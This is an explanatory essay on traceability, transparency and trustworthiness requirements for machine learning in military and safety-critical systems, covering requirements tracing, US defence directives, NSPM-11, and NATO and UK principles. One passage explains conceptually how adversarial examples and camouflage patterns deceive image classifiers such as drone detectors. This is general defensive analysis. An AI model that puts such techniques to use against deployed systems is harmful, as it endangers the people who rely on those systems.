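# Trustworthiness, traceability and transparency requirements for machine learning in military and safety-critical systems

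## What trustworthy, traceable and transparent mean for a learned system

In machine learning, engineers supply examples and an optimisation procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers that determine what the software does. Armed forces want such software for hunting mines, spotting drones and sifting surveillance data, and civil regulators encounter it in aircraft, cars and hospitals. Both ask that it be trustworthy, traceable and transparent, often with a qualifier such as "to the greatest extent possible". Because of how training works, all three requirements are harder to meet for learned software than for a program that a person wrote line by line.

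### How training produces behaviour

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with another number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. One classic function is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The outputs of the neurons in one layer are the inputs to the next.

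Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, build a small network that classifies a site on a map as successful or not from its two coordinates. Their data are ten sites with known outcomes, which might be oil-drilling sites. The coordinates pass through layers of two, three and two neurons, which have 23 weights and biases in total. These 23 numbers are the whole program. Training searches for values that make a cost function small. This function is the squared distance between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the ten sites.

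The standard search method for larger networks is gradient descent. The computer works out how a slight change in each parameter would change the cost, then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, this is p → p − η∇Cost(p), where p is the list of parameters and η is the step size, or learning rate. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical because it computes the gradient for all the parameters at once (*The New Associationism*, 2026). Each step usually uses one random example or a small batch, since going through the full dataset every time would take too much computation.

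Engineers choose the data, the layers and the cost function, but a search sets the weights, and it is not guaranteed to succeed. Even with 23 parameters, Higham and Higham's solver failed to find an acceptable answer from some starting guesses. When they added an eleventh data point and ran it again, the line between the two categories moved. Image-recognition networks are trained the same way but, according to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), often have hundreds of millions of parameters.

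### From requirement to code, and where the chain breaks

Engineers assure conventional safety-critical software largely by linking documents. *SWE-052*, in NASA's software handbook, requires project managers to maintain links in both directions between requirements, design, code and tests. Following the links forwards exposes requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and following them backwards exposes "orphan" code that has no requirement behind it and may do something nobody asked for. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, adds a middle layer of low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Although a link proves nothing by itself, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that it is valuable because it makes engineers think about why each piece of code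 is there and shows an assessor where they could not explain it.

A requirement numbered REQ-12 might be that the system must warn if range is under 5 km. One line of code implements it, `if range_km < 5: warn()`, with REQ-12 in a comment beside it. A tester tries 4.9 km and 5.1 km, which completes the trace from requirement to code to test.

Now suppose that engineers train a network for the same job on recorded ranges, each with the label "warn" or "do not warn". It has two neurons in the middle and one at the end, and training leaves these numbers, with r for the range in kilometres:

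```
h1    = σ( 1.3·r − 7.1 )
h2    = σ( −0.8·r + 3.1 )
score = σ( −4.2·h1 + 2.6·h2 + 0.57 )     warn if score > 0.5
```

At 4 km the network's score is 0.78 and the warning sounds. At 6 km the score is 0.14 and it does not. At 4.95 km the score is 0.48, so the warning does not sound even though REQ-12 requires it. The network's actual threshold is about 4.9 km. If the recordings contain no ranges between 4.8 and 5 km, the network classifies them all correctly and the training results do not reveal the fault. When a reviewer asks which part of the network implements REQ-12, the engineers can only point to all seven numbers, none of which is 5. If the customer wants the warning at 6 km instead, the programmer changes one character in the hand-written program, but the network's engineers have to relabel the data, retrain, and explain seven new numbers.

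The network in this example has only one input, so a tester could check the full span of ranges in ten-metre steps and find the fault in seconds. Testers can't do this for a network that takes camera images, because a camera can produce too many different images to check them all.

It is also an unfair comparison, since nobody would train a network to do what a line of code can do. This point is central to Aravantinos and Diehl's argument. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into requirements precise enough to program from, they could write the program themselves. They use a network because they cannot. On this account, the link is missing because of the task as much as the technology, and better documentation would not restore it.

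The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes the same break. With a learned component, it says, "those links are broken", because the lower-level requirements are simply the trained algorithm, perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace to anything at a higher level. Aviation researchers have looked for ways around this for low-risk systems, where the standard does not require the low-level link. But the wider mismatch persists, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still lists it as a recurring challenge for AI in aviation.

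*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to lost determinism. It argues that aviation's tracing rules assume the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network violates this assumption. This seems doubtful for a network with frozen weights. The small range network, for example, will give 0.48 at 4.95 km every time. The FAA accordingly treats "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, as deterministic, and separates them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Frozen weights still lack a stated reason for each number, and repeating a test does not supply one.

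*Grand Challenges of Traceability* asks whether the requirement that a car stop for pedestrians should be linked to particular parts of the network or to the million pedestrian images that trained it. Aravantinos and Diehl reject links to individual weights, because nobody can interpret what one neuron contributes, and propose links to the data instead. Engineers would divide "urban traffic" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and justify each training image by the part it covers. They would also record every trial version of the network with its score, so that a reviewer can check that each change was an improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl concede that a developer could cheat by hiding the failed trials. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments they print with the paper, raised the more serious objection that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the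 trained network meets the requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes much the same point, that engineers can show that single examples are covered but not that the requirement holds in general.

### The three terms

For a learned system, traceability therefore has to mean more than the link from requirement to code. It is the ability to reconstruct which requirements, data, training steps, model version and inputs led to a given behaviour. The annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) defines it similarly, as the capability to track data and events from development through to decommissioning. Most of this is achievable with discipline. Aravantinos and Diehl say a team must keep the dataset, the architecture and the learning configuration, down to random seeds and software versions, which together should identify the trained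 network uniquely. Such records establish a model's provenance, meaning its origin and history. An investigator could learn from them that version 14 was in use and that its training data contained no snow, but not why a particular weight is 2.6.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated use. Trust is what users feel, and they may trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), citing papers from 2021, describes numerous hospitals that had installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary algorithm meant to flag patients with a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of admissions. The evidence did not justify the hospitals' trust in it. The FAA avoids the phrase "trust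 in AI" and writes instead of the designer's duty to assure safety. That seems sounder, because a better screen layout can raise users' confidence without changing the error rate.

A high accuracy figure is not enough either. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, imagine an army that buys a radar network for detecting small drones and sets a minimum accuracy of 85 per cent. The manufacturer meets the minimum, but it has trained the network only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee has adjusted the data to reach the target. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the defenders have no time to reload, and the base is lost. The case is hypothetical, so it does not show how often this happens, but it raises the right question of whether the 85 per cent is believable for the conditions of use.

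Transparency means that relevant information about a system is available to a named audience. People often use the word more narrowly, to mean that someone can understand how a model reaches its outputs. There are two different ways to provide that understanding. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards to a model nobody can read, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the output.

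The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, a paper by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues for a NATO research meeting, describes how a common highlighting technique may mark parts of an object that are hidden in the picture and so cannot have influenced the output. Another technique fits a small readable model to the outputs of the large one. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan's 2025 study of military AI for a Canadian think tank, stresses that the result is an approximation and cites scholars who call what it yields "ersatz understanding". Official documents still blur the distinction. The European Defence Agency's annex defines interpretability as comprehensibility, explainability or understandability, and refers readers to LIME, a post-hoc method, for measuring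 it.

A model is not necessarily easy to interpret just because it belongs to a type considered interpretable. Svenmarck and colleagues note that decision trees produced by machine learning are hard if not impossible to interpret even on toy problems, although a person can draw them as diagrams.

### Transparent to whom?

Calling a system "transparent" means almost nothing without saying to whom. For example, publishing the 23 weights of Higham and Higham's network would fully disclose it, but a drilling manager would learn nothing from them.

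| Audience | Information that helps | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Current mode, known limits, signs of malfunction | Seconds to read it |
| Commanders | Conditions of the tests, error rates, what the system must not do | Volume of data, lack of training |
| Testers | The model, its training data, how the developer measured accuracy | Trade secrets |
| Investigators | Inputs, outputs, model version and human actions at the time | Logs that nobody kept |
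| The public | Purpose, rules of use, record of errors and harm | Classification |
| The adversary | Data sources, blind spots, thresholds | Secrecy, which protects only in part |

The FAA sets a fairly concrete standard for operators. A pilot needs a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions, which doesn't require inspecting the model's weights. The standard for commanders is less settled. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of a system connects, and what level of understanding would make the commander clearly accountable for the result. Janssens and Middeldorp answer that no commander can review a network's outputs in real time, because networks are used to handle more data than a person can. They say the developer should instead register in advance which data and measures a performance study will use, so that the buyer can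 check the claim before the system is used in battle. This is sensible, but it assumes the buyer has the expertise to notice, for example, that a dataset contains only dry weather.

Marijan separates "internal transparency", towards a military's own operators, from "external transparency", towards other states and outsiders. Governments mostly offer the internal kind. One valid reason is that details of how a system works may show an enemy how to corrupt its data or interfere with it. A document that helps an independent tester also helps an adversary, so if a transparency rule does not specify who may see the document, whoever holds it must decide.

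Each property can occur without the others. If a manufacturer logs every dataset, seed and software version but shows the logs to no one, its system is traceable but opaque. If a company publishes a model's weights without having kept a record of the training data, the model has some transparency but very little traceability. The rule `if range_km < 5: warn()` is readable and traceable, but useless if the threat requires a warning at 8 km. A mine detector whose designers have lost their training records could still prove reliable enough to use through thousands of blind trials in the waters where it will work. Trustworthiness is not fully separate from transparency, though, because it depends on evidence that somebody has to examine. A system that is opaque to everyone, including testers, cannot be trustworthy in this sense, however well it performs.

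### What deep learning offers, and two ways it fails

Armed forces accept these difficulties because the performance is hard to get by other means. The alternative is to write the knowledge down, which was tried at length. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which held large stores of hand-written rules about one subject. They worked within the narrow scope of their design but needed human experts to step in outside it, and few left the laboratory. A deep network instead learns useful features during training. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe how the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to larger combinations that match parts of familiar objects. They stress that these layers "are not designed by human engineers".

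In 2012, a deep network changed the field by winning the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, with far fewer errors than any rival. Deep networks have also outperformed older methods on military tasks. Svenmarck and colleagues report a trial in which researchers laid dummy mines, other man-made objects and rocks on the seabed and surveyed them with sonar from an underwater vehicle. A deep network detected more of the mine shapes and raised fewer false alarms than a traditional classifier. A navy that chooses the older classifier because its engineers can explain it may therefore miss more mines.

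Results like these hold for the conditions of the test. Accuracy can fall steeply under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention image-reading systems that were trained mostly on images of light-skinned patients and performed worse on lesions in darker skin. In Janssens and Middeldorp's other imaginary case, a drone detector performs well in both town and country. Its developers trained it only on fixed-wing drones, and it fails when an attacker flies one with rotors. The security officer had reasonable grounds for confidence, because every earlier threat had been fixed-wing.

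Trustworthiness is harder to assure in military use than in civil use. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. In the main white paper, the European Defence Agency's working group observes that an airliner's domain stays largely static, because regulation fixes routes and procedures, and changes come slowly and with notice. An enemy can change a military system's domain through concealment, deception and new weapons. Military data are also scarce, often secret, and liable to go out of date when a mission shifts to new terrain. The group concludes that effort must shift from assurance during development towards assurance at run time, with monitors that detect abnormal behaviour and switch to a backup. Evidence that a military system is trustworthy can therefore go out of date, and how soon depends partly on what the opponent does.

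Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, often too slightly for a person to notice. For example, a model might compute a score by summing 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change adds only about 0.0001 to the score, but together they add about 1, which may be enough to change the image's category. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but small, targeted changes add up in them in the same way. Svenmarck and colleagues warn that a camouflage pattern designed for the purpose and placed on the ground could deceive a drone's object detector. They add that such attacks can succeed even when the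 attacker does not know the model, which is why the table above lists secrecy as only partial protection.

The seriousness of this threat is disputed, even within the European Defence Agency's white paper. One passage treats tricks such as painting tanks pink as a remote concern while military AI still lacks basic abilities like driving across country without satellite navigation. A few pages earlier, the paper gives enemy deception as the reason military operating conditions keep changing. The earlier passage is more convincing, because an opponent has no motive to fool a system until it works. The agency's annex also supports taking the threat seriously, since it makes altered inputs one of five tests of reliability. The other four are performance on familiar data, performance on slightly different data, the ability to flag data unlike anything in training, and accurate estimates of confidence.

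### Three readings of "to the greatest extent possible"

Military policies often attach this phrase, or a similar one, to the demand for transparency. It doesn't specify what sets the limit, although it sounds strict. One example is a navy that is buying a network to find mines in sonar images.

The limit may be what the technology allows. The supplier must then use the best methods available, and the standard rises as research advances. How strict this is depends on whether the requirement applies before or after the model is chosen. If the choice is still open, the technology already allows a completely readable model, because anyone can build a short rule list for sonar images, even if it finds mines badly. Taken literally, the phrase would then rule out deep networks. If the navy has already chosen a network, the supplier only has to keep good records and attach the best explanation tools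 on the market, though those explanations may not match the model.

Alternatively, the limit may be performance, so that a supplier may sacrifice readability only where it would reduce accuracy, and only as much as necessary. The supplier then has to build a readable model as well, run both on the same seabed, and report the difference. Sometimes the difference is small. Svenmarck and colleagues cite a rule list for estimating stroke risk that performed about as well as other machine learning methods, and this reading would require using the rule list there. For the mines, the trial against a traditional classifier suggests that a readable model would be less accurate. Someone must still decide how many more missed mines to accept in exchange for readability, and an engineer has no special authority to make that choice. This reading also offers almost no excuse for poor traceability, since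 keeping records takes labour and storage but does not make a network less accurate.

Secrecy may instead set the limit on transparency, whatever model is used. A navy could classify a simple rule, or field a network no one can interpret and give its own testers every file. Secrecy can justify withholding information from the public and the enemy, but not from testers and investigators with the necessary clearance, and it never justifies failing to create a record. Whether a company's trade secrets also justify withholding information is a separate question. In Janssens and Middeldorp's hailstorm case, the manufacturer invoked trade secrets against its own customer, the army, after the sale, and the army accepted this.

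A contract that leaves the phrase undefined lets the supplier change its interpretation when convenient. The supplier can refuse to provide a readable model by saying that one would perform worse, then refuse to share the comparison that would prove this by citing secrecy. If the buyer asks to have cleared testers examine the network, the supplier can reply that nobody knows how to interpret one.

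## Military rules: the US principles, Directive 3000.09 and NATO

Most of the US military's traceability and transparency requirements come from five 2020 ethical principles and a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The main American rules on military AI ask for what is "appropriate", such as an appropriate understanding of the technology or appropriate levels of human judgment. This is a milder standard than "to the greatest extent possible", and whoever decides what is appropriate can ask for less as well as more. In 2026 the defence secretary and then the president issued memoranda that put speed first and contain little on traceability or transparency, but neither repeals the principles or the directive.

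### The five principles of 2020

The wording is based on *AI Principles*, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, sent to the defence secretary in October 2019 after a year of public listening sessions, expert consultations and practical exercises. The secretary adopted the five principles, with edits, on 21 February 2020.

| Principle | The board's proposal | The adopted version |
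|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | People also exercise care; "outcomes" disappears |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Engineering is advanced enough for technical experts to understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand the systems |
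| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with tests of safety, security and robustness | Well-defined uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness |
| Governable | Ability to detect and avoid harm; a human or an automatic mechanism can shut the system down | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences; ability to shut the system down |

Most of the edits make the board's draft less strict. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" matters for learned systems because a network can be effective under test conditions and still fail under distribution shift. However, changing every "should" to "will" made the wording stricter.

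The edit to "traceable" removed a condition on the state of the department's engineering. Under the board's version, if experts could not yet understand a type of system, the engineering discipline was not "sufficiently advanced", and a strict reader could have taken that as a reason not to build it. But the edit also widened the audience to "relevant personnel", which could include operators and commanders as well as engineers, though the adopted version doesn't define who counts as relevant.

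Under the final version of the principle, these people should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should also be transparent and open to audit. A deep network can meet all of these requirements. In the earlier example of a small network that warns of short ranges, the team would comply if it had kept its recordings, labels and training settings and could take an auditor through them. It would not have to explain any of the seven numbers. This standard is far less demanding than civil aviation's line-by-line tracing, but it is probably sensible, since nobody can trace requirements to weights.

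The traceability principle covers how people build and operate a system but does not mention records of what the system did on a particular day, which a team could easily supply. Without those records, an investigator examining a mistaken strike could receive every file from the developer and still not know which image the network had received or which version of the model was running. Full traceability includes both the developer's files and these records.

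### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The principles cover all of the Department of Defense's AI. For weapons, the department also has *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a November 2012 directive of the same name and number. Both versions require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

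The 2023 revision changed little about approvals but added a good deal on transparency. Officials played it down. One, quoted by DoD ManTech, called it "a clarification, not a major change", and Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the rewrite, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not alter the approval requirements. The 2012 version did not mention artificial intelligence. The new version reproduces the five principles in full, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them, and adds tests specific to AI. A new clause also requires the technologies and data sources in a weapon's design to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

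The heading above this clause limits what it requires by calling for "appropriate" design, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause, so a decoy launcher needs less than a missile. The wording "explainable by" personnel, rather than "explainable to" them, also narrows it, because a person must be able to give the explanation but the software does not have to produce one. A supplier could comply by training two engineers to describe the system properly, without any interpretable model or post-hoc explanation tool. "Data sources" is ambiguous, since it could mean the images that trained a network, the sensors that feed it in combat, or both.

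A smaller edit to Directive 3000.09 shows how loosely drafters use "traceable" and "transparent". The 2012 version required the operator's screen to give "traceable feedback on system status", and the 2023 version changed "traceable" to "transparent". Neither version defines the adjective, and both seem to require the same thing in practice, that operators can see what state the weapon is in.

The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Until they do, programme managers have little guidance beyond the word "appropriate".

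### Who reviews a weapon, and when

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding.

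| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the interface, training and doctrine confirm it |
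| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A regime exists to catch changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| AI principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

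A working group prepares the papers, with officials from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. The officials must check that the interface is readily understandable and gives transparent feedback. Neither of their checklists repeats the clause on transparent and auditable data sources. The checklists cover that requirement only through the item on AI principles, one of which is "traceable". A reviewer who reads that item quickly could approve a weapon without asking where its training data came from.

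A drone that circles over an area, recognises tanks with a neural network and attacks them by itself needs both approvals. If an operator picks each tank from the drone's suggestions, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs neither, although the network, its training data and its errors may be identical. The directive's design and testing requirements still apply to the semi-autonomous drone, but no senior official has to confirm that the drone meets them. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire are also exempt from the approvals, as long as they target equipment and not people. So are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

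Later, engineers retrain the autonomous drone's network on new images. Every weight changes, but the mission and the list of targets stay the same. The drone needs a new review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define how to measure that difference. With good records, officials could at least see what was added to the data and how the test scores changed. Without them, they would have to rely on the developer's account or test everything again.

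The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exclusion, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

The directive applies only to weapons. It therefore doesn't cover a program that sifts surveillance video and proposes targets to a human planner, even if the planner relies heavily on the proposals. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap in US policy and argues for updating the definitions. In June 2026 an official inaccurately told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, which defines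 autonomous weapons as weapons that can engage targets without further operator input.

### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy (2026) for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. His central claim is that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend.

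Under the memo, vendors should be able to deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary procurement criterion. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to fast fielding, alongside contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute. The memo mentions neither and doesn't explain how the board's power relates to the directive's own waiver procedure.

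Hegseth also redefined "Responsible AI", previously the department's term for putting the principles into practice. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the memo bars models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a demand central to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. These changes do not address whether anyone can trace or explain a model's behaviour.

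Some of the memo's orders would improve traceability anyway. Every part of the department must maintain catalogues of its data, and contractors must document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect to them without the original contractor's help. Hegseth wants both so that developers can access data and swap components quickly. The catalogues would also help auditors find out which dataset a model used, provided that someone records which version of the data went into each version of the model.

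### NSPM-11 and the meaning of controllability

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It replaces a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden and applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its policy on assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines all four terms.

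| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Nearest principle of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Reliable |
| Robustness | Ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions" | Reliable, in part |
| Steerability | Ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives | None |
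| Controllability | Ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary | Governable |

The robustness requirement in NSPM-11 goes further than the 2020 principles, which call for testing only within a system's defined uses. This is an improvement in principle, because an enemy will try to push a weapon outside the conditions its designers had in mind. But compliance is very hard to demonstrate, because testers would have to sample conditions that nobody listed in advance.

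The words "traceable", "transparent" and "explainable" don't appear in the memorandum. One could argue that controllability includes these requirements, because monitoring a system's operation requires information about it, and an operator can't correct a fault without some idea of what went wrong. The memorandum also orders that no company may materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials can enforce that only if they know which version they have, which is part of traceability.

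The overlap covers only the period of use. Monitoring can show an operator that a system is misbehaving, but it can't show an investigator why if the cause lies in data that someone collected or labelled months earlier. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a US strike early in the war with Iran that hit a girls' school. The building was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Monitoring the outcome would reveal the mistake, and corrective action would mean removing that label from the list. Investigators need provenance records to find out who entered the label, when anyone last checked it and how many other labels came from the same source.

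Engineers can also correct a system without understanding why it failed. If a drone's network mistakes tractors for tanks, they can add a thousand pictures of tractors, retrain it and see the error disappear in tests. The system is then controllable in the memorandum's sense, and also steerable. But the engineers still don't know whether the network relied on the shape of the vehicle or on the ploughed field behind it. If it relied on the field, it may make the same error with combine harvesters. Controllability is closest to the 2020 principle "governable", which requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off. None of the four terms corresponds to "traceable".

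The memorandum orders a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard methods for testing and verification within 120 days. Any of these could require development records, but the memorandum does not make that mandatory.

### Which rules are in force

The 2020 principles still apply. Neither of the 2026 memoranda revokes them, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office dated 14 October 2026, treats them as the basis of current policy. The principles have the force of the directive for weapons, but weaker standing for everything else. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the six tenets for putting the principles into practice come from a memo, not a department instruction, though people in the field understand their importance.

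*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, NPR, 2026) describes the auditors' survey of officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the 378 that the department had reported by February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that helps the whole department apply the guidelines had authority to hire ten people but had filled three posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

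NSPM-11 also gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans for a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons, due to begin operating by October 2027, and doesn't mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence that there isn't one, since the department could have finished an update without releasing it.

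### The case for speed and the case against

In arguing for speed, NSPM-11 says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. A slow review can also harm soldiers if it leaves them without a working defence against drones. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who wrote the current directive under Biden, is fairly relaxed about a revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust is partly justified, since a commander has good reason to avoid a weapon that might hit friendly troops.

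Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubts that the incentive is enough. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. His office lists six questions, including how the department would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, what protects civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the department has studied how an adversary might deliberately provoke an accident to turn a host country against an American base. A commander's interest in reliable weapons does not protect very well against that last risk, because the harm would fall on the whole alliance and not on the unit that fired.

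Outside groups disagree about what NSPM-11 does. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* stresses its call for rigorous testing and verification, which the article describes as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. The text supports both readings because it orders both testing and faster adoption without giving either priority.

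Hegseth compares the risk of delay with the risk of imperfect alignment but estimates neither. He also groups together requirements that take very different amounts of time to meet. Realistic trials against a clever opponent take months, so they do conflict with speed. Records of datasets, model versions and test results are mostly a by-product of competent engineering, and software can log them automatically. These records may even save time, because a team that knows exactly what changed since the last version can focus its tests on the change. If the department wants to install new models every month, it will have to rely on such records more than it did when software changed once a year. In its 2022 strategy, as GAO describes it, the department similarly argued that responsible development would speed adoption by overcoming users' hesitancy.

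### What Congress is trying to fix in law

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that do not come from statute, so it now matters a great deal which rules Congress has enacted. So far, those rules mostly concern reporting. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes an enacted section on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The section amends the previous year's law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons to include provisions on legal reviews.

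The Senate's version of the defence bill for 2027 goes further. According to NOTUS, it would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive, and neither document defines it.

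The bill's reporting duties would probably do more for traceability than its bans. To explain an accident to Congress, the department needs logs from which to reconstruct it, so a duty to report gives it a reason to keep records even where the acquisition rules on data and model records have gaps. Reporting would also give people outside the department a count of failures. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and the House and Senate must agree on a single text before any of it becomes law.

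### NATO, Britain and the European Defence Agency

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in its strategy of October 2021, including one on "explainability and traceability". It says AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification by NATO, member states or both. The principle resembles the American one but doesn't specify who should be able to understand the applications. It also combines explainability and traceability, which can occur separately, and it isn't clear whether a system with only one of them complies. Member states own most of the alliance's weapons, so in practice each state decides whether its own systems comply.

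Britain has done more to turn its principles into duties. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published five principles. One of them, "understanding", requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that designers build in the means for them to do so. JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets out how the ministry's own organisations must apply the principles, including by appointing senior officers responsible for AI. The US principle does not mention outputs. An engineer who can describe how a network was trained has met most of it, but the British principle also requires the person who receives an alert to understand what that alert means. With current deep learning, that has to mean knowing how often such alerts are wrong and in what conditions, because a faithful account of why the network produced a particular alert is rarely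 available.

The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper is not binding, but its definitions and reliability tests, described earlier, make it more useful to an engineer than the NATO principle. Its definition of traceability covers the period of use, which the American principle leaves out, and a buyer can write its five tests into a contract. A state that wanted to make NATO's phrase "appropriately understandable" more specific could start with the white paper.

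### Does predictability help the enemy?

Armies have their own reason to be wary of these rules, because an enemy may also learn to predict a weapon that is predictable to its owner. For example, if a drone always flies home when it loses its satellite signal, an enemy who discovers the rule can send every such drone home with a jammer. Directive 3000.09 creates a similar weakness by requiring a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits to break off or ask the operator for further input. An opponent who can push the weapon past those limits, or cut its link to the operator, has an easy defence.

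The usual reply is that transparency does not require publication. The American texts already restrict it to "relevant personnel", and a department can give cleared testers every file without showing the enemy any. But an enemy without the files can still watch the system's behaviour on every sortie, may recover the software itself from wreckage, and can use adversarial examples that work without knowledge of the model.

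Such leaks weaken the objection more than the reply. If an enemy can learn how a drone behaves by watching it, keeping the design file from the owner's testers protects nothing. Opacity also does not make a network less predictable. A network with frozen weights is still deterministic, and an enemy who captures one can run thousands of images through it to find those it gets wrong. These errors would surprise an owner who had never examined the network.

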